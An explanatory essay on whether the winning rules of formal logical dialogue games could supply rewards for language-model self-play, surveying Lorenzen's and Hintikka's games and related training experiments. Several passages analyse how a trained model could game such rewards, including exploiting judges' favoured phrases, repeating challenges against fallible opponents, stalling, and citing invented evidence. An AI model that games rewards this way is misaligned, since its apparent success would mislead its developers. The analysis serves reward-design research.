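# Can the winning rules of formal dialogue games serve as rewards for language model self-play?

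## Self-play rewards and formal dialogue games: the background

A formal dialogue game is a contest in which two players argue over a claim under exact rules, which also determine who wins. Logicians have designed such games since the late 1950s, mostly to explain what words like "and" and "every" mean and what it takes to prove something. Self-play is a machine learning method in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. It produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and researchers now also use it on language models. Self-play needs a winner at the end of every game, and formal dialogue games have one. Could rewarding language models for winning these games teach them to argue well, without anyone judging the arguments?

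### Reward, and why self-play suits Go

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm receives a number (the reward) for each of a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The model does not need worked examples of the right behaviour, but what it learns depends heavily on the source of the reward.

In board games, the rules supply the reward with almost no extra work. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) opens with the match that made this famous, in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. A year later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of each game and at first played random moves against itself. At the end of each game, the system applied the rules to the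 final position and recorded +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its neural network learned to predict both that number and the moves favoured by a search based on its predictions. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and in a later match it lost none of the 100 games.

Go and chess are zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, give three reasons why such games suit language models as well. The game engine computes the outcome, so the reward is checkable. Play generates as much training data as anyone wants. And because the same model sits in both seats, the opponent improves along with it, so a beginner meets a beginner and an expert meets an expert. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on text games that another model had invented, and its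 average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. (Most of that came from imitating a larger model's play. The small model's own self-play added the last 2.4 points.)

The arithmetic of the update matters later, so here it is. In a zero-sum game the two players' results always add up to zero, which leaves nothing to increase if the algorithm averages over both seats. Li and colleagues therefore treat each seat in turn as the learner and hold the copy in the other seat fixed. Each play then contributes to the adjustment of the model in proportion to

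(R − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here R is the learner's result, τ is the record of its play, π(τ) is the probability the model gives to the moves in that record, and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction of adjustment that makes those moves more likely. The baseline b is ideally the expected result for the learner's seat. Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of the time and loses the rest. The expected result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a win pushes the model towards its moves with a weight of 0.6, and a loss pushes it away with a weight of 1.4. If the result was certain in advance, R equals b and the weight is zero.

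### Arguments have no final position

If two models argue for twenty exchanges about whether a city should close its centre to cars, the transcript contains every move, but no rule of English turns it into a reward of +1 or −1. One side may have been more eloquent, the other may have had the last word, and either may have been right. Go avoids this problem because its rules determine who won, and there is no question outside the game for a player to be right about.

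*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines a language game as an interaction protocol plus a scoring function. The protocol is a set of rules, expressible in code, for how one or more players exchange language, and the scoring function gives each player a number at the end. Debate, negotiation and role-play all fit this definition. The protocol is usually easy to write, but a good scoring function is harder to design. A system that trains on its own output has no direct access to what its designers want and must rely on a proxy, and Schaul's main worry is that the model will learn to exploit that proxy. Reinforcement learning can correct the model's behaviour in response to feedback but cannot correct the feedback itself. Schaul proposes using many narrow games instead of a single universal one, arguing that people can design a reliable score for a narrow game.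 Formal dialogue games are among the narrowest and best-defined language games.

The score comes from a program, a person or another model. Programs work well for mathematics and coding. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A set of software tests can also assign the reward. A model cannot persuade such a checker to change its score. But many questions, including the one about cars, have no reference answer.

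People can compare answers to almost any question, but not millions of times. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to train a reward model on human preferences and use it to score answers. According to Schaul, human preferences are aligned by definition but break the closed loop, while a learned reward model restores the loop but can be exploited, especially on material unlike its training data.

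The remaining option is to have a language model judge who won. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that researchers have begun to train such judges with checkable rewards, partly in the hope of reducing reward hacking. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as when a debater learns which phrases a judge rewards. Experiments have measured it in model judges. In a dialogue game with a formal win condition, a program could judge the argument instead of a language model.

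### The parts of a formal dialogue game

One player, the proponent, states a thesis and defends it. The other, the opponent, challenges it. Four kinds of rule govern what follows.

- Rules for allowed moves. If a player asserts "A and B", for instance, the other player may demand either half, and the first must then assert it.
- Rules for taking turns, which also settle which earlier moves a player may still answer.
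- Rules that bring the play to an end, for example a limit on repeating the same challenge.
- A win condition. In the oldest family of these games, a player who must move and has no allowed move left loses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines a game by four mathematical objects: a set of things the players can choose, a function that assigns each position to the player whose turn it is, and, for each player, the set of plays (complete runs of the game) that count as wins for that player. No play is a win for both players, and normally every play is a win for one of them, so there are no draws. *Games and Logic* expresses the win condition as a payoff function, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Replacing the 0 with −1 gives the reward that Li and colleagues use, except that theirs also covers draws. In Schaul's terms, the rules of a formal dialogue game already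 include a scoring function.

A language model can write anything on its turn, including things that are not moves in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that illegal moves can be handled by making a player who breaks the rules lose at once, and that this does not change the winning strategies.

Many rule-bound debates do not meet this standard. In the medieval exercise called *obligationes*, a respondent accepted a usually false statement and then had to answer questions without contradicting himself. Although the aim was clear, a program could not have refereed the exercise, because the textbooks derived its rules from general principles of sound reasoning and a teacher could discover new ones. For the same reason, *obligationes* were not logical games in the modern sense on the encyclopedia's reading, which the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes disputes.

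### Winning a play and having a winning strategy

A play is one run of the game from the first move to the last. The proponent can win a play even when the thesis is not logically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives an example, paraphrased here, in which the thesis is "It is raining, and if it is raining then it is raining." The proponent may assert an atomic claim, one that the rules do not break down further, only if the opponent has asserted it first. If the opponent demands the second half of the thesis, the proponent states "if it is raining then it is raining". The opponent challenges this by asserting that it is raining, the proponent repeats that assertion, and the opponent has no move left, so the proponent wins. If the opponent demands the first half instead, the proponent loses, because the opponent has not yet asserted that it is raining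 and the proponent may not assert it first.

Logicians care about the winning strategy, which is a function from positions to moves that wins for the player who follows it, whatever the other player does. The two players cannot both have one, because if each followed theirs, both would win the same play. If the game has finite length and both players see all the moves, one of them must have one. The thesis and the rules therefore determine which player has a winning strategy before anyone moves, and the result of a single play doesn't show which player that is.

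In these games, validity corresponds to the proponent having a winning strategy. Winning a single play must be a weaker condition, because a program can always determine who won a finished play, but no program can decide whether each formula of standard first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "if", "not", "all" and "some") is valid.

The central difficulty for training is that the reward depends on who wins each play, while the logical result depends on whether a winning strategy exists. Self-play can narrow this gap, because an improving opponent will stop making the mistake in the rain example, and the proponent will then stop winning on that thesis. How far the gap narrows depends on how good the opponent becomes, which the reward does not measure. A proponent that wins 95% of plays may have a winning strategy that it sometimes fails to follow, or it may face an opponent that has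 not found the refutation.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that plain self-play with a single network does not always converge. In games where the only equilibrium requires random choice, such as rock-paper-scissors, the players circle around it, and only their average over time converges. The theorem does not cover a finite dialogue game with open moves, because one player can win without randomizing, though training may not find out how. Under the update formula above, once the proponent reliably wins on a thesis, R equals b in every play and neither player learns anything more from that thesis. Training therefore needs a steady supply of new theses whose outcome the models cannot yet predict, and the rules of the game do not provide them.

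### Logical form, validity and truth

Most of these games work on the logical form of a claim, which is its structure in terms of "and", "or", "if", "not", "all" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Form* gives the example "John danced if Mary sang, and Mary sang; so John danced." Its form is "B if A, and A; so B". Whatever claims replace A and B, true premises will never lead to a false conclusion. In "John danced if Mary sang, and John danced; so Mary sang", the premises can be true and the conclusion false, because John may also dance when Mary is silent.

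A sentence is valid if its logical form alone makes it true. "If some birds cannot fly, then some birds cannot fly" is valid. "Some birds cannot fly" is true because penguins, for example, cannot fly, not because of its form. Some dialogue games test validity and others test truth. A game for validity needs no facts, so a win in it establishes none. For example, a proponent with a perfect strategy for "if the moon is cheese, then the moon is cheese" has shown nothing about the moon. A game for truth needs someone to supply the facts first. Most of what people argue about, including the cars in the city centre, is a matter of truth or probability, and validity is only a part of it.

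The grammar of an ordinary sentence also does not reliably show its logical form. "Homer talked" and "Nobody talked" have the same grammar, yet "Nobody" does not name someone who talked. Whether "He is bald" is true depends on who "he" is and on how little hair counts as bald. There is no agreed procedure for settling such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* reports "little if any agreement" on what determines the form of an arbitrary sentence. This is a practical obstacle to using the games as rewards, because the form determines the allowed moves. Before play can start, someone or something has to translate the sentence into a formula, a step called formalization. If the translation changes the meaning, the game will still produce an exact result, but for a different claim.

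### The traditions, and four questions for each game

Most of the games come from three traditions. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz founded dialogical logic, in which an assertion is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*. Jaakko Hintikka's semantics uses similar moves for "and", "or", "all" and "some" but settles atomic claims by looking them up in a given model, a fixed description of the facts, so the game tests whether a claim is true in that model. The study of persuasion dialogues, developed by Charles Hamblin and later by Else Barth, Erik Krabbe, Douglas Walton and Henry Prakken, stays closer to how people argue. It separates stances that Lorenzen did not distinguish, such as asserting, assuming and conceding, and tracks each player's commitments. AI safety debate, a later proposal from machine learning,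 borrows from the games on formulas and has a judge decide the winner.

Whether any of these games could supply a useful reward comes down to four questions.

1. What must someone supply before play? Go needs a board and a rulebook. A dialogue game may also need a formula, a table of facts or a stock of ready-made arguments, and preparing these can amount to much of the work that the reward was supposed to save.
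2. Who or what declares the winner? A program may do it from the record of moves alone, or it may depend at some point on a person or a model, in which case the weaknesses of human and model scoring come back in at that point.
3. What does a win under best play show? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses a version of this on all logical games, under the name of the "Dawkins question" (after Richard Dawkins, who asked something similar about games in evolutionary biology): what does a player achieve by winning? It judges that Lorenzen never gave a convincing answer.
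4. How can a player win while being wrong? A weak opponent is one way and a bad translation is another, and each game adds its own. If some such route is easier to learn than sound argument, training will tend to find it, since the algorithm has only the number to go on.

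## Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogues: winning by logical form alone

Paul Lorenzen proposed dialogue games as a basis for logic at a philosophy congress in Venice in 1958. He had run into trouble defining propositions in terms of proof because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on the subject, a statement that is still undecided would then not count as a proposition. Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz defined propositions in terms of games instead. On their definition, a claim is a proposition if there is a game about it in which every play ends after finitely many moves, with one player winning and the other losing.

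Self-play needs a winner, and Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogues decide one by logical form alone. Someone has to supply a formula, but no facts, and a program can referee, so no judge is needed.

### Challenges and defences

Each logical word has a rule for challenging a claim built on it and a rule for defending that claim. These rules are the same for both players.

| Claim | Challenge | Defence |
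|---|---|---|
| A and B | Demand A, or demand B | State the half demanded |
| A or B | Ask which | State A, or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |
| Everything is F | Pick an object | State that this object is F |
| Something is F | Ask which | Pick an object and state that it is F |

The rules for "and" and "or" differ in who chooses the half to be defended. The challenger chooses for "A and B", because a player who claims both should be able to defend either. A player who claims "A or B" may choose the easier half, because they have claimed only that one of them holds. Similarly, the challenger chooses the instance for "everything", and the defender chooses it for "something". A player whose "not A" is challenged has no defence and can only challenge A in turn.

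Atomic claims do not appear in the table, so nobody can challenge them. The standard rules also leave out "is the same thing as", because logicians have not agreed on how to treat it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A second set of rules, the structural rules, governs the play as a whole:

- The proponent opens by stating the thesis, and the players then alternate.
- Every later move challenges an earlier statement or answers an earlier challenge.
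- A player may repeat a challenge only a limited number of times. Each player chooses a limit at the start, the opponent first.
- The proponent may state an atomic claim only if the opponent has already stated it. This is the formal rule.
- A player who must move and has no legal move loses.

Winning depends on logical form alone mainly because of the formal rule. It binds only the proponent, who therefore cannot bring any facts into the game and must build the whole defence from the opponent's statements. The encyclopedia traces this restriction to the idea, from Plato's *Gorgias*, that an arguer can have no better ground than the other side's concession.

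The rule about answering challenges has two versions. In the classical version, a player may return to an old challenge and answer it again, within the limit on repeats. In the intuitionistic version, a player may answer only the latest open challenge, and only once. Intuitionistic logic is the logic of constructive mathematics, where a proof of "A or B" must contain a proof of A or a proof of B.

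An example thesis is "If Ann and Bob are at home, then Ann is at home", where p stands for "Ann is at home" and q for "Bob is at home". In this example, neither player may repeat a challenge.

1. The proponent states the thesis: if p and q, then p.
2. The opponent challenges it by stating the first part: p and q.
3. The proponent would like to answer with p, but the opponent has stated only "p and q", not p by itself. So the proponent challenges "p and q" and demands the left half.
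4. The opponent states p.
5. The proponent states p, which answers the challenge in move 2.

The opponent now has to move but cannot, because nobody can challenge p and the thesis has already had its one challenge. The proponent therefore wins. The opponent never had a choice, so this single play is also a complete winning strategy.

### The completeness theorem

Usually the opponent does have choices, and a winning strategy is then a tree. It contains one reply for the proponent at each turn and a branch for every move open to the opponent, and the proponent wins on every branch. The central result about these games is the completeness theorem. It establishes that the proponent has a winning strategy for a formula exactly when the formula is valid in intuitionistic logic, if the game uses the intuitionistic rules, or in classical logic, if it uses the classical rules.

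Lorenz claimed the intuitionistic result in the 1960s, but Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, notes that the argument had gaps, which later authors tried to fill. Walter Felscher published a complete proof in 1985. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave algorithms that turn any winning strategy into a proof in a standard logical calculus, and vice versa. Felscher's rules allow endless plays, which Lorenz's definition had ruled out. In 2014 Nicolas Clerbout proved the classical result for games whose limits on repetition keep every play finite.

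So if training gave a model a winning strategy, the model would have something equivalent to a proof. But the training algorithm works from individual plays, not whole strategies. Genot and Jacot (2017), in *Logical Dialogues with Explicit Preference Profiles and Strategy Selection*, point out that the opponent can show a thesis is invalid by winning one play, but the proponent can show it is valid only by winning every play the opponent can force. Even then, the opponent's win shows invalidity only if the proponent played well. For example, the thesis "p and q, or else if p then p" is valid, yet a proponent who chooses to defend "p and q" loses.

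### A false win against a careless opponent

Changing one word in the thesis about Ann and Bob gives "If Ann or Bob is at home, then Ann is at home", which is invalid because Bob may be at home alone. The opponent challenges it by stating "p or q". The proponent cannot state p yet, so the proponent asks which one holds. If the opponent answers p, the proponent repeats it and wins, but if the opponent answers q, the proponent has no move left and loses.

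With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the proponent's expected reward against an opponent who answers at random is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A perfect opponent always answers q, so the expected reward is −1, which is correct because the thesis is invalid.

That assumes the proponent can ask only once. Under the usual rules the proponent sets its own limit on repeated challenges, and may put the same question m times. If the opponent wrongly answers p with probability e each time, the proponent wins unless the opponent gets all m answers right. The expected reward is

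1 − 2(1 − e)^m

| Opponent | Asked once | Asked up to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random (e = 0.5) | 0 | 0.998 |
| Wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1) | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| Perfect (e = 0) | −1 | −1 |

An opponent who is right 90% of the time therefore loses most plays to a proponent who keeps asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a large limit generally gives a player little advantage, because someone who can answer a challenge once can answer it again. That is true of players who don't make mistakes, but language models do make them, and they would easily learn to keep asking.

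Self-play would probably correct this mistake, like the one in the rain example. But in a longer formula, the refutation may require several correct choices in a row, and the opponent may not find it for a long time.

A more direct repair uses a variant that Genot and Jacot describe, which logicians introduced for their proofs. After the proponent wins, the opponent may go back to its last choice and try another option, continuing until none remain. In the example, the opponent who answered p returns and answers q. If the reward depended on the whole series, and the opponent had to try every option, a careless opponent could no longer give the proponent a false win.

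When the proponent claims "Everything is F", the opponent can pick any of infinitely many objects to challenge it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that it is enough to consider one pick, a name that has not come up before, because a proponent who can defend the claim for an arbitrary object can defend it for every object.

But the repair leaves the second model with little to do. A program can go through the opponent's options by itself, so the training reduces to one model learning to write proofs that a program checks. That may be a good way to train a model, but it is not really self-play. And if a formula contains no "everything" or "something", a truth table can settle whether it is valid in classical logic without any players.

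### The same thesis, won and lost

"Ann is at home or Ann is not at home" has the form "p or not p". The opponent asks the proponent which side to defend. The proponent is not allowed to state p, because the opponent has not stated it yet, and so has to answer "not p". The opponent challenges "not p" by stating p.

Under the intuitionistic rules the proponent has now lost, because there is no defence against a challenge to "not p", nobody can challenge p, and the proponent cannot answer the earlier question again. Under the classical rules the proponent may answer that question again. Since the opponent has just stated p, the proponent can now answer p and wins.

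One structural rule thus turns a reward of −1 into +1, with the same thesis and the same first four moves. Each result is correct in its own logic, since the two logics disagree about "p or not p". But whoever sets up the training has to choose a logic first, and the game provides no basis for that choice. The classical win is also a strange thing to reward in a model that is meant to learn to argue. The proponent answers that Ann is not at home, waits for the opponent to contradict this, and then agrees with the opponent. The game allows this change of answer, but it would look evasive in a conversation.

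### A bare fact

"Paris is the capital of France" contains none of the logical words in the table, so it is an atomic claim. The proponent may not state an atomic claim until the opponent has stated it, so the proponent cannot open with this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the rules requires the opening move to be a non-atomic formula, so no game can start. If the training program counts an illegal move as a loss, the proponent gets −1.

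It also gets −1 for "Lyon is the capital of France". Adding some structure does not help. "Paris is in France and Lyon is in France" is true but loses as soon as the opponent demands either half. A good opponent beats every claim that is not logically valid. "The city should close its centre to cars" would probably enter the game as a single atomic claim and lose without any discussion of cars.

### Small changes to the rules

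There is a good deal of evidence that it is risky to adjust these rules for a training environment, say by shortening the plays or relaxing the formal rule.

If the proponent can always win on A and can always win on "if A, then B", it should also be able to win on B. This property, called closure under modus ponens, is a minimal test of any rule set. Alama and Uckelman (2010), in *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem*, show that a seemingly harmless change to the classical rules can remove this property. The change lets the proponent state an atomic claim when answering a challenge to an "or", even if the opponent has not stated it.

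Now the proponent can win "p or p" by answering p, and can win "if p or p, then p" because the opponent has to supply p. But the proponent still can't win p alone. A model trained under these rules would be rewarded for both premises and punished for the conclusion. (The paper's example uses "p or not p" in place of "p or p". Under the rule as worded, the opponent seems able to avoid supplying p by answering "not p", but the simpler formula makes the same point.)

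Alama's own experiment went wrong in another way. Alama wanted a game for a logic between intuitionistic and classical logic that accepts "not p, or not not p", and so let the proponent state p once the opponent had stated either p or "not p". This made the intended formula winnable, but it also made "if not p, then p" winnable, because the opponent has to open with "not p" and the proponent can then state p at once. Alama adds that the resulting set of formulas may not be closed under modus ponens.

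The problem also affects factual claims. If the thesis is "not not p", the opponent challenges it by stating "not p", the proponent challenges that by stating p, and the opponent has no move left. A proponent could therefore receive a reward of +1 for "It is not the case that Lyon is not the capital of France", and for the same sentence with any other town in place of Lyon.

Leaving a rule out can be as bad as loosening one. Felscher's game for classical logic includes a rule that the opponent may react only to the proponent's latest statement. Removing this rule from the intuitionistic game doesn't change which formulas are winnable. But when Alama and Uckelman removed it from the classical game, the opponent could repeat an old defence forever. The proponent could then no longer win any play in which the opponent had defended, which made even "if p and q, then p" unwinnable.

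The wins in this damaged game pass the modus ponens test but fail substitution. "If p, then not not p" is winnable, but not after replacing p with "p and p" throughout. Whether a sentence is winnable therefore depends on how finely someone has divided it into atomic claims, which should make no difference to a valid form. Alama concludes that nobody has a general theory of which rule changes are safe. For training, the sensible choice is an unmodified rule set that already has a completeness proof.

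Players would be tempted to stall even without such an accident. Genot and Jacot observe that a player who wants only to win will usually prefer a draw to a loss, and so has a reason to drag out a lost play. A training run has to cut off endless plays and assign them a reward. If that reward is 0, the losing side gains a point by stalling. If a cut-off counts as a loss for the proponent, the opponent has a reason to stall instead.

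Genot and Jacot respond by giving the players a shared aim that ranks above winning. Both players first want to find out whether the thesis follows, as soon as possible and even if it means changing their minds. Each wants to have been right only after that. These preferences give the players their own reasons to avoid delay. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss includes only the preference for having been right.

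### Letting facts in

The simplest way to bring facts into the game is to let the opponent concede some premises before play starts. The proponent can then use them, and the game tests whether the thesis follows from them, which is closer to real argument. For example, if the opponent concedes "whatever reduces pollution is worth doing" and "closing the centre to cars reduces pollution", the proponent can win with the thesis "closing the centre to cars is worth doing".

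The disagreement is now about which premises to choose, and someone makes that choice outside the game. Contradictory premises are a particular danger, because everything follows from a contradiction in both classical and intuitionistic logic. If the opponent has conceded both p and "not p", the proponent challenges "not p" by stating p, and the opponent has no answer, whatever the thesis. Genot and Jacot's players agree that their common ground must be consistent, but the game doesn't cover how to repair it if it turns out not to be.

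Lorenzen and Lorenz's early work gave priority to what they called material dialogues, in which atomic claims have content and the players can argue about them. Later work concentrated on the formal games. Critics from Hintikka onwards have complained that these are not real dialogues, because they deal only with the logical words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Immanent Reasoning, a recent attempt to restore the content, which Shahid Rahman and colleagues set out in a 2018 book. A player can attach a reason to a statement, and the other player can ask for one. In the encyclopedia's example, a player offers a passport as the reason for stating that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal.

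Each kind of atomic claim gets its own rule in place of the formal rule. For whole numbers, a player who states that n is a number must also state, if asked, that n + 1 is. Suppose the thesis is that 2 is a number, given that 0 is.

1. The opponent concedes that 0 is a number and asks the proponent to justify 2.
2. The proponent first asks the opponent for the successor of 0, and then for the successor of that. The opponent has to state both.
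3. The proponent cites the definition of 2 as the successor of the successor of 0. The opponent has already stated that this is a number, so the proponent wins.

A program could referee this play, because someone has written down the rule for successors and the list of definitions. Claims about nationality, pollution, rents or the causes of a war would each need a different rule. Each rule would have to define what counts as evidence, and someone would then have to examine that evidence. A language model can cite a passport that doesn't exist. Unless the program can check, the easiest way to win is to invent reasons. If a person or another model does the checking, the game depends on a judge again.

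Other games avoid the problem by fixing the truth values of atomic claims beforehand. Hintikka's game takes these values from a given model. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (2026) builds its formulas from 0 and 1 using only "and" and "or", so every atomic formula already has a value.

### Opponents or partners?

A zero-sum reward makes the two players pure adversaries, but philosophers disagree about whether Lorenzen's players are. Catarina Dutilh Novaes holds that the original games are purely adversarial. Wilfrid Hodges holds that they are not entirely adversarial, because some attacks help the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both views and finds no consensus.

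The plays above support both Hodges and Dutilh Novaes in part. In "if p and q, then p", the opponent's challenge asserts "p and q", from which the proponent extracts p. In "p or not p" under the classical rules, the opponent's last challenge is the statement the proponent needs. These challenges help the proponent, which supports Hodges. But the opponent makes them only because it has no other legal move and may not pass, which fits Dutilh Novaes's description of the game.

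Hodges also makes a broader objection in *Dialogue Foundations* (2001), a published exchange with Erik Krabbe. He argues that competitive games offer helpful metaphors and representations but do not really explain logical notions, and that some of the standard explanations "simply don't work". Krabbe defends Lorenzen's dialogues in reply. The objection matters less for training than for philosophy, because the completeness theorem holds whether or not the game explains what "or" means. The reward could therefore be correct even if Hodges is right.

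Dutilh Novaes's own account of deduction is more relevant in practice. In it, a prover tries to show that a conclusion follows from premises, and a skeptic grants the premises, asks why each step follows and looks for counterexamples. On this account, the deductive method gradually absorbed the skeptic's role, so someone writing out a proof now plays both roles. A prover who leaves no gaps doesn't need a separate skeptic, and neither would a model that had mastered the formal game. A second copy of the model could still look for gaps in its proofs, but a program can do that more reliably.

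## Hintikka's evaluation game and the agents trained to play it

Hintikka's evaluation game is played on a given model, which supplies the facts. Under Lorenzen's formal rule, by contrast, a proponent cannot win with a plain fact such as "Paris is the capital of France". According to Väänänen's *The Strategic Balance of Games in Logic* (2022), Hintikka was probably the first to state the evaluation game's rules explicitly. Researchers have since trained neural networks on this game by self-play, which provides direct evidence on whether its win condition works as a reward.

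### The rules

A model here is a collection of objects and a record of which atomic claims about them are true. The record can be a short table or a program that computes each answer, as a calculator does for arithmetic. The players break the formula into smaller parts, starting with its outermost logical operator.

| Current claim | What happens | Next claim |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The opponent picks a half | The half picked |
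| A or B | The proponent picks a half | The half picked |
| Everything is F | The opponent picks an object | This object is F |
| Something is F | The proponent picks an object | This object is F |
| Not A | The players swap roles | A |
| Atomic claim | A program looks it up in the model | None: the proponent wins if it is true, the opponent if it is false |

"If A, then B" counts as "not A, or B". The players swap roles at "not" because someone who defends "not A" is attacking A. (Many papers call the proponent the verifier and the opponent the falsifier.)

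Every step removes a logical word from the formula, so a play cannot have more steps than the formula has logical words. Players cannot repeat a challenge or stall, although they can in some versions of Lorenzen's dialogues.

Abdelmeged (2014), in *Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments*, gives an example from arithmetic. The thesis is that for every x from 0 to 1 there is a y from 0 to 1 such that

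x·y + (1 − x)·(1 − y²) ≥ 0.5

1. The thesis begins with "for every", so the opponent picks x, say 0. The claim is now that there is a y with 1 − y² ≥ 0.5.
2. The proponent picks y, say 0. The claim is now 1 ≥ 0.5.
3. This is atomic and true, so the proponent wins.

The proponent played well here, but always answering 0 would be a poor strategy. With y = 0, the left side is 1 − x, so the opponent would win by picking any x above 0.5. If the proponent always answers 0.5, the left side is 0.75 − 0.25x, which never falls below 0.5, so the proponent wins whatever the opponent picks.

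### Truth as a winning strategy

Väänänen defines a formula as true in a model if the proponent has a winning strategy, and this agrees with the usual definition of truth in logic. If "A or B" is true, at least one half is true, and the proponent can pick it. If "A and B" is true, both halves are true, so the opponent has no false half to pick. "Something" works like "or", and "everything" works like "and". A proponent who starts with a true thesis can keep the current claim true at every step until the play reaches a true atomic claim. If the thesis is false, the opponent can keep the current claim false in the same way.

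A winning strategy in Hintikka's game shows only that the thesis is true in one model, whereas in Lorenzen's formal game it shows that the thesis is valid. "For every number there is a larger number" is true of the whole numbers, but false if the model contains only the numbers from 1 to 10, because the opponent can pick 10. A reward for truth should give the proponent +1 for "Paris is the capital of France" and −1 for "Lyon is the capital of France", and the game does this when the model is a table of capitals.

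A winning strategy may exist that no program can find. *Computational Problem Solving Using Generalized Semantic Games* (Abdelmeged, 2013) considers the claim that a function f from whole numbers to whole numbers takes its smallest value at some x. This is true of every such function, but no program can find the right x for every f, since it would have to compare infinitely many values. A proponent can therefore lose while defending a true claim. The proponent can win if allowed to take back moves, starting with x = 0 and switching to y whenever the opponent finds a y with a smaller value. The values are whole numbers, so they cannot decrease forever, and the proponent eventually wins.

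### Jars on a ladder

Xu and Lieberherr (2019), in *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, tested whether self-play could find winning strategies in this game. They used a stress-testing puzzle in which a tester has k identical jars and q throws to find the highest rung of a ladder from which a jar survives the fall. The problem is to find the tallest ladder for which the tester can always succeed. A tester with one jar has to go up rung by rung, because the first break ends the search, while a tester with as many jars as throws can halve the remaining ladder each time.

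Let G(k, q, n) mean that k jars and q throws are enough for a ladder of n rungs. Xu and Lieberherr's formula is

G(k, q, n) = there is an m such that G(k − 1, q − 1, m − 1) and G(k, q − 1, n − m)

The proponent picks m, the rung to throw from. The opponent then picks one half of the "and", and so decides whether the jar breaks. If it breaks, the tester has one fewer jar and searches the m − 1 rungs below. If it survives, the tester searches the n − m rungs above. The proponent wins when no rungs are left to search, and loses if rungs remain but the jars or throws have run out.

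The complete game also has an opening phase, in which the proponent names the largest n that works. The opponent either attacks that claim or counters that n + 1 would work too. If the opponent counters, the players swap roles.

Xu and Lieberherr followed AlphaZero's training method, with one neural network for the opening phase and another for the throws. In each round the system played 100 games against itself, trained on the results, and matched the new networks against the old ones for 40 games. They chose a puzzle with a known solution so they could check every move against a table of correct answers.

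Computing time limited the complete game to seven jars, seven throws and ladders of up to 130 rungs. The players needed about 80 rounds to settle. Xu and Lieberherr also trained the throwing phase separately for fixed ladders. With n = 128, the proponent learned to halve the ladder every time, which is the only way to win. It never found a way to win with n = 129, where none exists. Two smaller tests with three jars also matched the table.

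So the win condition worked as intended on a small problem. As expected, though, learning stopped once one player won every time. Xu and Lieberherr note that the losing player may then be far from perfect, although in their runs it still played fairly well. The losing player's skill matters if the aim is to train a good critic as well as a good defender.

The printed formula also contains a slip. Seven throws, each with two possible results, can distinguish 128 answers. One of those answers is that no rung is safe, so the formula allows a ladder of at most 127 rungs, while the paper's table and experiments use 128. A later paper by the same group has a formula that counts possible answers instead of rungs, which gives 128. The program presumably counted that way. If it had followed the printed formula, the best proponent would have received −1 instead of +1 at n = 128, and the play would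 not have shown why.

### From one puzzle to many formulas

The jar puzzle always has the same formula with different numbers. In *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, Xu and Lieberherr (2020) moved on to quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable is true or false. An example is "there is a p such that for every q there is an r such that (p or q) and (not q or r)". The proponent sets the "there is" variables, the opponent sets the "for every" variables, and the proponent wins if the rest of the formula comes out true. Deciding such formulas is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

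Xu and Lieberherr represented each formula as a graph so that a neural network could process it. Each variable had two nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation, and each bracket had one. Edges recorded which variables occur in which bracket and the order in which the players set them. Each player had its own network because a shared one mixed up the two sides.

The experiment used 20 randomly generated formulas, half of them true, each with 21 variables and 9 brackets. Each formula was a separate game, so the experiment did not test whether skill on one formula carries over to another. To check the results, an existing solver, GhostQ, determined whether each move kept a winning position. The player who should win was then tested against every possible sequence of moves by the other side.

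In all 20 cases, the player who should have won came to dominate, so training correctly identified whether the formula was true. But against every possible sequence of moves, these players won only 87% of the time on average for true formulas and 85% for false ones. Self-play can therefore identify which player should win before that player has learned a complete winning strategy, and the win rate between the two trained players doesn't show the gaps in that strategy.

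The exhaustive check took one to two thousand plays per formula, and that number doubles with each additional variable the opponent controls. Xu and Lieberherr could not extract the strategy from the network to check it with less computation. The formulas were small enough to solve without learning, since 21 variables have about two million combinations of values.

*First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr, 2021) presents a general framework called Persephone, which automatically produces the game from a first-order logic formula and its model, including the role swap at "not". It records the current subformula and the choices so far as a list of numbers. The reward is 0 until the last move, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

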